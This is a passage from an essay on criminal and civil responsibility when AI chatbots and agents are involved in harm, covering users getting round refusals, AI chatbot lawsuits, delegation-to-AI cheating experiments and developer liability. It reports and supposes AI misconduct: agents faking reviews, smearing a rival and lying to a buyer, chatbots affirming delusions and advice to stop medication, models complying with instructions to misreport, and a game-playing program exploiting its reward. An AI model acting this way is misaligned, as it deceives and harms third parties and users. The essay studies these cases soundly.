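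Prosecutors dropped the case against the wife in April 2026 because they could not prove an "overt act" and investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical records, according to Mix Nation's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). She faces no charges, and no court has found that she poisoned anyone or meant to. A criminal attempt requires an act as well as an intention, and a record of someone's questions is mainly evidence of intention.

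Even that evidence can be ambiguous. Her husband, James Gates, has since sued OpenAI. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, his complaint alleges that she asked ChatGPT about a poisonous plant and said she was afraid her husband might feed it to her. A poisoner might invent that story, but a woman who really feared her husband might ask the same questions.

The complaint also describes a handwritten list of substances and doses, some marked "lethal", with reminders to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. The list, if genuine, is stronger evidence against her than the questions. The reminders are weaker evidence, because the complaint says she thought her husband was spying on her, which would give her another reason to clear her conversations. WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs* reports that both spouses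 had made claims of domestic violence.

Deliberately getting round a refusal is stronger evidence. When a chatbot declines a request and explains why, the user learns how the request looks to others. If he then lies about who he is or why he is asking, he can hardly claim later that it never occurred to him that the answer could hurt someone.

Getting round a model's refusal shows that a user knew of the danger and wanted the answer anyway, but not that he wanted the harm. Novelists and people who test models for weaknesses also try to get round refusals, and customers lie to chemists out of embarrassment. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests too, and a gardener who can't get advice on killing slugs will rephrase his question without meaning any harm. The evidence that a user wanted the harm is much stronger if he asks about a particular victim, such as when his neighbour gets home from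 work, because a novelist wouldn't need to know that.

### Leaving the means open

Suppose Gwen owns a guesthouse and tells an AI agent to fill it by June, without mentioning reviews. The agent posts forty glowing reviews from invented guests. It also posts a dozen reviews in which other invented guests report finding mice in the guesthouse across the road. The owner of that guesthouse loses most of his summer bookings.

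*The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more serious case, in which a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and it commits insider trading, attacks a competitor's computers or sets up a pyramid scheme. The post concludes that the user never intended a crime and that nobody is responsible for it. It will often be right about the user's intention, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible, because a person can be at fault for harm she didn't intend.

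What Gwen intended depends on which methods she meant to leave open. People who say "I don't care how you do it" usually mean that any honest method will do. If Gwen had fake reviews in mind as one acceptable method, her intention covers them, just as the burglar's covers the kitchen window. If they never crossed her mind, it doesn't, even if she would have agreed to them had the agent asked, because intending something takes commitment to it and not just willingness.

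She may still have been reckless. If she knew that agents with goals like this sometimes fake reviews, and let hers run unsupervised because June was coming, she consciously took a risk with her neighbour's business.

Wilful blindness is worse. A wilfully blind person strongly suspects something and avoids confirming it so that he can say he didn't know. The US Supreme Court borrowed the idea from criminal law in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). It held that the person must believe that the fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts then treat him much as if he had known.

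Gwen would meet both conditions if she noticed a review praising a balcony that her guesthouse doesn't have, guessed that the agent was inventing guests, and switched off its activity reports. She would not meet them if she was merely careless about reading the reports. This kind of ignorance is easier to arrange with an AI agent than with a human assistant, who might mention having spent a week inventing guests. If Gwen does read the reports and leaves the reviews up, she ratifies them and can no longer say that she didn't know.

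### Cheating at dice

An experiment on small-scale cheating helps show what people want when they give vague instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple computer program in one of three ways.

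| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly inflated or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

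In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those who had the option did so, and their rates of honesty were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues counted every position on the dial except "maximize accuracy" as dishonest, so someone who set it at random would have had only a one in seven chance, about 14%, of counting as honest. But random choices can't explain the whole result. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated in this way did so to the fullest extent, at least twice the share that chance would produce.

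Those participants can't easily say that they left the means open. The die had already been rolled, so the program could increase their profit only by misreporting the result, and telling it to maximize profit amounted to asking it to lie. The experiment shows that many people who would not lie themselves, or explicitly tell a program to lie, will ask for a lie indirectly. Gwen's instruction was different, because a guesthouse can fill its rooms honestly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who give agents ambitious goals secretly want them to cheat.

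Participants in a later study wrote their instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who asked for whatever seemed right and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". An employee who got this note from his boss would know what she was hoping for. She would still have that intention, though hinting at it would make it harder to prove.

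The later study also compared human and machine helpers. The 390 participants who wrote instructions asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, with no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. In a similar experiment on tax, in which undeclared income cost the Red Cross money, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%. Honesty depended much more on how participants could give their instructions than on whether a machine or a person received them.

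On the die rolls, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, carried out 93% of fully dishonest instructions, while people carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. On the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. The newer models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions.

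These models are all old now, so the numbers are a poor guide to what current ones would do. The human figure is more lasting evidence of what users lose when they delegate to a machine that obeys. A person who refuses to cheat gives his boss a chance to reconsider. If a machine complies at once, she intends to cheat just as much but loses that chance to change her mind.

### Intentions that grow in conversation

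On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes in detail what Chail had discussed with a chatbot.

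On 2 December, Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. He told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. But it had also told him his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, and then agreed that they would be united in death.

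Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought these replies might have influenced Chail. One believed that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. The other, whom the prosecution had instructed, said the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea, because he had ordered the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika, and had looked up the royal family's Christmas arrangements in September. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and that the idea wasn't a product of mental illness. He accepted that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas Day and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot.

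Hilliard still considered Chail's responsibility significant. He reduced each sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder, made further reductions for the guilty pleas, and imposed nine years in total. Chail was to stay in a secure psychiatric hospital until he was well enough for prison. Hilliard considered the chatbot as part of Chail's delusions and gave no separate reduction for its encouragement.

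If Gates's allegations are true, ChatGPT was involved much earlier in the North Carolina case. According to his complaint, his wife first used it for work and household questions, then began asking about her marriage, and it became "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her fears. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises the claim that the chatbot fed her delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him. When she asked whether a poison would show up in an autopsy, it allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". OpenAI replied that safety was a top priority, and that it had banned the user and given information to the police.

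These are one side's claims in a pending lawsuit, about a marriage that was breaking down. They are also hard to reconcile as an account of his wife. The more ChatGPT had persuaded her that she was in danger, the more any plan would look like the act of a deluded and frightened person, and the less like cold-blooded murder. That is no problem for Gates, because he is suing the company, not his wife. The claim quoted in the Hindustan Times headline *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) could be true without reducing her share of the blame, just as Sandra's help would not have reduced Dennis's.

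A chatbot can also encourage a belief without encouraging a crime. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid delusions of the man who killed her and then himself. Yet *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that the publicly available chats contained no talk of killing her. If those chats are the whole record, they could explain why he was afraid, but not when he decided to kill her or whether the chatbot had any part in the decision.

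Complete chat logs may be unusually good evidence of what a user intended. An investigator can see who first mentioned violence, what the reply was and whether the user's next message was more definite. There is no such record when a man's friend talks him into a crime over several months of drinking together.

### Is an encouraged intention less one's own?

People often get their intentions from one another. If a woman's brother suggests that she visit Lisbon and she books a flight, the intention to go is hers because she made the commitment.

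Chail saw his change of heart in the same way. He told the police that he gave up because he remembered the chatbot saying that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this. But Chail also insisted, "It was me that changed my mind." If the chatbot's encouragement had made the plan partly the chatbot's, its remark about living should have made the surrender partly the chatbot's too. It is more natural to say that Chail made both decisions and the chatbot influenced them.

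Criminal law takes much the same view of human incitement. Someone who talks a friend into burning down a barn is guilty, and so is the friend. The main exception is entrapment. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), an undercover Prohibition agent posing as a fellow war veteran kept asking a man for whiskey until he fetched some. The Supreme Court held that the man could argue that the government had induced an otherwise innocent person to commit the crime. He would have had no such defence if a friend had pestered him in the same way, though he would have intended to supply the whiskey in either case. The defence exists because the state shouldn't create crimes in order to punish them, so it doesn't apply to someone encouraged by a company's chatbot.

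Manipulation is a better reason for leniency. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago deceived him into thinking she is unfaithful. The intention to kill her is Othello's, but some of the blame shifts to Iago, although not nearly enough to excuse a murder. Lies matter more when they would justify the act if they were true. A man who honestly believes an intruder is about to stab him may have a defence if he strikes first. A woman who believes her husband might poison her one day has good reason to leave the house, but her belief would not justify poisoning him.

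Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, notes that AI can exploit cognitive vulnerabilities to manipulate users. This may happen without anyone intending it. A chatbot that developers have trained to be agreeable can go on confirming a user's suspicions long after a friend would have lost patience or called for help. People often choose advisers who will tell them what they want to hear, and Chail seems to have gone to Sarai for approval as well as company. But a user may be too lonely to have any other adviser, or too ill to realise that he has chosen one.

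In English law, diminished responsibility is a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. It applies if a recognised medical condition caused an abnormality of mind that substantially impaired the killer's ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself, and if the abnormality helps to explain the killing. Chail could not use this defence because he had killed nobody, but the judge considered similar questions when sentencing him.

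The defence also helps to answer the question about ownership. It is for people who intended to kill or seriously injure someone but whose condition makes them less culpable for acting on that intention. A killer without the intention would not be guilty of murder, so he wouldn't need the defence. A user whose judgement has collapsed during months of conversation with a chatbot could be in the same position as those it covers, provided that he has a recognised condition and wasn't merely talked into acting. He might fail the tests that applied to Neil, because he can no longer respond to reasons or would have rejected the way he came by his attitudes. The intention would still be his and not the chatbot's, but it would be unfair to blame him for it as if his judgement had been sound when he formed it.

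The table applies these distinctions to five invented users, with the grades of fault from the Model Penal Code.

| Case | User's fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses to write a threatening letter. The user lies about why he wants it, gets the letter and sends it to frighten his former wife into leaving town | Purpose | Frightening her is his means of making her leave. The lie shows that he knew how the request looked |
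| A psychotic man spends weeks telling a chatbot that his neighbour is poisoning his dog. It keeps agreeing, and he burns down the neighbour's shed | Purpose, but with less blame | He meant to destroy the shed, but illness and a false belief had impaired his judgement |
| Gwen guesses that her agent is faking reviews and switches off its reports so that she won't find out | Knowledge, through wilful blindness | She was almost sure and took a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth |
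| Gwen knows that the agent faked reviews last summer. She tells it to behave and lets it run unsupervised | Recklessness | She was aware of a serious risk to her neighbour and took it for the sake of bookings |
| Gwen has never used an agent before. She gives it her passwords and goes away for a month without thinking about what it might do | Negligence, if the lapse is gross | She was unaware of the risk, but a reasonable owner would have thought about it and checked |

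## What does the developer intend?

A developer's deliberate choices about a model affect every reply, though it makes most of them months before any harmful conversation begins and usually never hears of the people involved. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) concludes that an output is a composite of many people's intentions, and that courts can trace them and hold each person or company responsible for a share. His argument is mainly about what courts should do. Hilbert is a computational social scientist at the University of California, Davis, and has given expert evidence in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

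### Five layers of decisions

Suppose a company trains a chatbot and sells it as a companion for people who live alone. Walter, a widower with a heart condition, talks to it every evening. He begins to suspect that his pills are making him ill. The chatbot keeps agreeing, he stops taking the pills, and a month later he has a stroke. Nobody at the company wanted this or knew that Walter existed. The table sorts the decisions behind the chatbot's replies into Hilbert's five layers.

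| Layer | Who decides | In Walter's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the developer | The company decides to train the model to produce replies that people rate highly |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | It hires graders, who prefer warm replies to blunt ones |
| 2. Deployment | The company that offers the product | It advertises "a friend who is always on your side" and gives no warning about medical advice |
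| 3. User interaction | The user | Walter asks whether his pills could be poisoning him, and asks again whenever he feels unwell |
| 4. Duty of care after release | The operator and the user | The company leaves complaints about similar conversations unread. Walter doesn't ring his doctor |

Hilbert puts most weight on the objective function, because no machine-learning system can start learning until somebody has chosen one. This is true even of unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data. He compares choosing the objective function to setting targets for an employee, who works out the steps herself but is still following orders.

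He then asks three questions about each layer:

1. **Attribution:** What did this party do intentionally, and under what description? The company intentionally trained its model to please people. It didn't intentionally advise Walter to stop taking his pills.
2. **Causation:** Did the party's decision help to cause the harm, and could the party have foreseen harm of that kind? If the model picked up a bad habit by accident, a court would also ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A company that rewards agreement can foresee that its chatbot will agree with sick people. Walter would bear more of the responsibility if he had tricked the chatbot into ignoring a sensible safeguard.
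3. **Apportionment:** How large is the party's share? This depends on the answers to the other two questions. If nobody can separate the contributions, a court can make each party liable for the whole loss.

### A die with too many sides to count

Hilbert uses dice to distinguish choosing a result from choosing a process. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land and has chosen the result, whereas someone who makes a fair six-sided die has chosen only the odds.

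Now suppose that a fair die causes damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01%, and thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the person who keeps rolling. The chance is about 0.08% (1 in 1,296), because any number will do in his example. His figure is about right for a number named in advance, such as five sixes (1 in 7,776). If a million customers each roll five times, the manufacturer should expect about 770 accidents, although it can't predict who will have them.

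On this comparison, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer didn't choose the sentence Walter read, but did shape the odds that he would read something like it. Hilbert concludes that randomness doesn't excuse the developer, and that a court should judge those odds rather than the particular output, by asking whether a reasonable company would have designed the model differently or warned people about it.

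The comparison makes the developer's position look simpler than it is. The odds of a die are easy to calculate, but nobody can test a model on everything users might type. Hilbert himself puts the number of possible inputs to GPT-4 at about 1 followed by 640,000 zeros. A developer may therefore be unaware of a weakness until users find it, and a person who is unaware of a risk can be negligent but not reckless. Users also change the odds, as Dennis did when he asked for a fraudulent advertisement and so made one far more likely.

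### Where the developer's intention stops

A developer who chooses a training objective doesn't necessarily intend every strategy that training produces. The AI company DeepMind trained a program to play Atari video games by rewarding it for scoring points. In a game about knocking down a wall with a ball, the program learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. The engineers intended the program to score highly, but they hadn't planned this strategy.

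Hilbert describes a healthcare algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It belonged to a class of tools that affect about 200 million Americans a year. The designers used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed, with the unexpected result that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. The designers chose to use costs, but nothing suggests that they wanted the bias or needed it for their plan to succeed.

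According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one recruitment system automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. Two such exact ages are hard to explain unless somebody picked them. This system resembles the die with one face, because the rule's purpose was to reject older applicants.

A defender of Hilbert might compare the developer to a burglar who intends to use whichever window is loose. A developer that rewards any reply people like may likewise intend all such replies. But most developers also train their models to refuse some requests, which is more like locking the windows of a house. A developer that overlooks a request the model should refuse has not decided to allow it, just as a homeowner who misses a window has not decided to leave it open.

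Hilbert also holds that the chain of intention from the objective to the output never breaks, however weak it becomes. That is true of the causal chain, but an intention can help cause an output that doesn't express it, as with the letter of condolence for a colleague who was only leaving his job.

His main comparison, to raising a child, has the same difficulty. In a case he cites, a court held that parents who learn that their child is bullying someone online have a continuing duty to supervise the child. If they do nothing, they are at fault for failing to supervise, but the child's insults don't express anything the parents meant.

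Foreseeing a harm is also different from intending it. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end. Anscombe was right about means, but Walter's stroke was not a means to anything the company wanted. The company would have kept collecting his subscription if he had stayed healthy. The remark comes from Anscombe's essay "War and Murder", which defends the distinction between what people intend and the side effects they merely foresee, so it gives little support to an argument that treats the two as the same.

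The chatbot's agreeableness is different. If the company made it agreeable to keep customers talking, then the company intended it to agree with them as a means to that end, and the replies to Walter express that intention. Those replies also encouraged a heart patient to stop his treatment, but they don't express an intention by the company to do that.

Hilbert can reply that he never said developers intend particular harmful outputs, and that he says people rarely do. In his view, responsibility comes in grades, from purpose down to negligence, and a party is more responsible the more specific its intention about the output was. A party can be liable simply because its deliberate decisions made that kind of harm a foreseeable risk.

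This explains well why the company might owe Walter compensation, but it leaves little of the claim about intention, since negligence doesn't require intention. If the company is liable because it was careless, it would be simpler to say so than to look for its intention in the reply.

Specificity is also an unreliable guide to blame. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge with his eyes shut has no particular car in mind, but that hardly makes him less to blame. A developer may write, word for word, the message that its chatbot shows to suicidal users, including a helpline number. That message is as much the developer's own as any output could be, but nobody would blame the developer for it.

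### Knowing that somebody will be hurt

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. A similar calculation, with 0.01% of 20 billion weekly messages, gives two million.

These figures are rough because they combine OpenAI's earlier estimate with a later count of users. They also measure how many people show signs of illness, not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, and at that rate a group of 900 million would include about three million people with the illness. Many of the 630,000 would presumably have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot.

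Hilbert cites more worrying evidence from a study of chat logs. ChatGPT endorsed delusions in 30% of its replies to users who endorsed them in 15% of their messages. That suggests the chatbot sometimes encouraged delusions, although it doesn't show how many people got worse because of its replies.

Suppose a company were practically certain that its chatbot would make 500 of its 900 million users dangerously ill over the next year. The risk to each user would be about one in 1.8 million. Practical certainty is the Model Penal Code's test for knowledge, but the company would be practically certain only that somebody will be harmed, and not even close to certain that any particular user will be.

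Carmakers have been in this position for a century. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and every large carmaker can be practically certain that some of next year's deaths will involve its cars. Nobody charges them with murder for that. One explanation is that they don't know who the victims will be. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, takes this approach and would treat near-certainty as intent only if the harm threatens a particular person, or someone in a small group in a limited area.

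But not knowing who the victim will be can't be the whole explanation. A blackmailer who puts one poisoned bottle among a million on supermarket shelves has no idea who will drink it, and each shopper's risk is tiny. Yet he is practically certain that somebody will die, and most people would say he killed that person knowingly. He differs from a carmaker mainly in that he has no good reason for creating the risk, while cars get people to work and to hospital.

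Recklessness is a better category than knowledge for carmakers and chatbot developers because it covers only substantial and unjustified risks, so it requires weighing risks against benefits. Knowledge depends only on how certain the person was, and applying that test to products sold to millions would condemn the makers of cars, ladders and aspirin along with the blackmailer. Five hundred seriously ill people are a substantial harm, particularly if the company could have prevented it cheaply, though its lawyers could argue that a risk of one in 1.8 million isn't substantial.

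Prosecutors in Indiana treated Ford in roughly this way. In 1978, three teenagers died after a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. The prosecutors argued that Ford had known for years that the fuel tank was dangerous, but they charged the company with reckless homicide, not with knowingly killing anyone. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

For a chatbot, an equivalent case would need evidence that a safer design was available. Hilbert cites a benchmark that tests how safely models handle emotional grooming and manipulation. Scores range from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 to 90% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored only 8%, and its later GPT-5.4 fell to 77%.

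He concludes that the scores reflect commercial choices. The scores do show that companies could build much safer models, which would help someone trying to prove negligence. But a charge of recklessness would depend on whether somebody at OpenAI knowingly accepted the drop from 90% to 77% or whether it was an unnoticed side effect of some other improvement. Only the company's internal records could show which.

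### Helping a wrongdoer one has never met

Walter hurt only himself, but when a user attacks someone else, the developer may also face a claim that it helped. Criminal law generally requires a helper to intend that the crime succeed. Civil law can also hold people liable for knowingly giving a wrongdoer substantial assistance, and American courts have tried to define how much knowledge and assistance liability requires.

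In one leading case, Linda Hamilton lived for five years with a burglar named Bernard Welch. He went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery, some of which he melted down in a furnace in their garage. She kept the books and handled payments from his customers. One night he killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary. She wasn't there and apparently didn't know about the killing, but a court held her liable for it because she had knowingly helped run a burglary business, and violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

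The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how far most technology companies are from Hamilton's position. After a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for the terrorist group ISIS, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for allegedly letting ISIS use their services to recruit and raise money. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that ISIS was among their billions of users, but they had treated it like any other user, and the family mostly faulted them for failing to act.

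Under Twitter v. Taamneh, a court needs stronger evidence that the helper consciously took part if the assistance was slight, and can infer this more easily if it was direct and extraordinary. ChatGPT's alleged help in the Florida case was more direct than Twitter's in the Istanbul case, since nobody alleged that the nightclub gunman had used Twitter to plan his attack. But the inference still has to be about somebody who knew what was happening. ChatGPT replies automatically, so there may have been no such person unless someone at OpenAI had seen the conversation.

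In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court took an even narrower view of liability for copyright infringement in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Investigators working for Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about illegal copying over roughly two years. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 customers for copying during that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

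All nine justices sided with Cox. The majority held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. Knowing that some users will infringe isn't enough. A copyright owner can prove this intention only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what users do. The ruling doesn't decide what such a company owes people who are injured or killed. But the distinction it draws would also separate the company behind Dennis's chatbot, which could point to millions of honest customers, from one that advertised to swindlers.

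Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone gives another person a gun knowing that they will shoot somebody with it, a court could find that the giver intentionally aided the shooting, even if he didn't want it to happen. Cox's knowledge was much vaguer. It knew which connections people had used for illegal copying, but not whether the customer, a relative or a neighbour had done the copying.

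She compared this with a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. The Supreme Court rejected that claim too. Both cases support the view that knowing some percentage of people will do wrong is very different from knowing that a particular person will.

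### When the company has seen the account

An AI company can know much more about a user than Cox knew about a household, because it can store whole conversations and scan them for signs of danger. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. Families of victims have sued the company.

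If that account is right, OpenAI knew about a particular person and not just a percentage. But its knowledge falls well short of that in Sotomayor's gun example, because suspecting someone in June is different from being certain of a shooting the following February. Banning the account also suggests that OpenAI didn't intend to help its owner. The more serious complaint is that OpenAI didn't warn anyone.

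American law doesn't usually punish people for failing to prevent a crime unless they had a duty to act, as the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in the Twitter case. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists have such a duty: when a patient threatens an identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. If a court extended this duty to chatbot companies, OpenAI could be liable for a careless decision even if it never wanted to help the shooter. It would be hard to decide how worrying a conversation must be before the duty applies, since reporting every violent conversation would send the police to many people who were only writing fiction.

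### Whose intention counts as the company's?

A company's intentions usually have to come from people who work for it. American federal courts generally hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. For many serious crimes, the stricter Model Penal Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind" near the top of the company, but Parliament has since made companies liable for economic crimes that their senior managers commit.

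These rules pose a problem for Uthmeier's remark about charging ChatGPT with murder if it were a person. Suppose OpenAI had employed a person to type the answers, and he had worked out the student's plan and wanted it to succeed. He would be guilty as a principal. But he would have been acting on his own wish for a massacre, not trying to benefit his employer, so his intention would probably not count as OpenAI's.

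Knowledge is easier than intention to attribute to a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank had failed to report. Suppose that, at the company that made Walter's chatbot, a researcher knows that the chatbot agrees with deluded people, an engineer knows that the problem gets worse in long conversations, and a manager knows that lonely customers talk to it for hours. Together they know that the product is dangerous for someone like Walter, though none of them has drawn that conclusion.

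American courts have been much less willing to assemble an intention from fragments in this way, with good reason. Combining what several people know can produce more knowledge, but it can't create a commitment that nobody made. A committee can commit itself to something its members oppose by following a voting procedure, but these three employees never took part in a common decision. A message from the manager that read "keep it agreeable, the deluded ones never cancel" would be far stronger evidence of intention, because it would show a decision to profit from the danger, even if the manager still hoped that nobody would have a stroke.

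### Rules that don't depend on intention

Walter's family could probably ignore most questions about the developer's intent, because neither negligence nor product liability requires anyone at the company to have intended harm. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his stroke. A product liability claim would focus on whether the chatbot had a defective design or lacked a proper warning.

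Such a claim can still be hard to prove, because outsiders can't easily show which training decision made the chatbot so agreeable. Hilbert suggests that courts should presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company prove that it took enough care. This seems fair, because the company has the records. He also mentions the American fund for people injured by vaccines, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

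He points to several court cases as evidence that judges are already moving towards holding AI companies responsible. In one, a jury found in 2026 that Meta and Google had harmed a young user through the design of Instagram and YouTube. The companies couldn't rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post, because the claims concerned their own design choices. But the jury also found "malice, oppression, or fraud", which shows that a company's state of mind can still matter when a jury considers punitive damages on top of compensation.

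A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law removes only that one defense and doesn't attribute the system's output to anyone's intention.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour, if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An explanatory passage adds that the company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" may let a company argue that its chatbot's flattery was an unintended result of training.

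In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the Act will prevent the harm that chatbots do through long conversations. A chatbot can reinforce someone's unhappiness over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant, and telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it. Walter's case fits this description. He knew that his companion was a chatbot, and a regulator who read any single reply might have found it merely sympathetic.

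### What Florida is asking for now

Florida began a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, which was still under way on September 8 (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Attorney General Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against the company on June 1 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). A private lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting.

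On September 28, Uthmeier asked the judge in the state's case to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has more safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request is mainly meant to prevent future harm, so the judge could decide it without finding that anyone at OpenAI intended the replies of April 17, 2025, to help a murderer.

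Uthmeier will also push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He wants companies to answer for how they design and control their technology and for how people use it, according to Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

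Companies deliberately design and control their chatbots, so a law could reasonably punish them for doing it badly. The words "aid or abet" are harder to apply. If the new law required the company to intend the crime, it would add little to Florida's existing rule on principals. If it required the chatbot to intend the crime, a jury would have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything. Legislators could avoid both problems by making it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous chatbot, but that law would punish companies for risking other people's lives rather than for aiding murder.

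## Does the model have intentions of its own?

Hazel wants to buy a used caravan and asks the dealer's AI agent about a stain on the ceiling. The agent replies that the roof has never leaked, although it has just read a service record that lists two leaks. The dealer, Rupert, told the agent to sell caravans and said nothing about lying. The developer tried to train the model to be honest. If the lie expresses an intention to deceive Hazel, that intention isn't Rupert's or the developer's, so only the model could have it.

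### What a goal would have to be

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. For example, a chess program's opponent can predict its next move better by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are than by studying its circuits or code. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reports Dennett's view that a system counts as having intentions if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well in a wide range of cases. By that standard, Rupert's agent intends to deceive Hazel if assuming so reliably predicts what it does next, such as making excuses when she asks for the service record.

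A thermostat's behaviour can also be predicted by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 17. List answers that attributing goals to a system has to explain it better than an account that leaves them out. The thermostat fails this test because a description of its switch explains it completely. List thinks a chess computer fails as well, because a rule that turns each position into the next describes it adequately. Human behaviour is far too complicated to describe this way, and the behaviour of a sufficiently complex AI system may be too.

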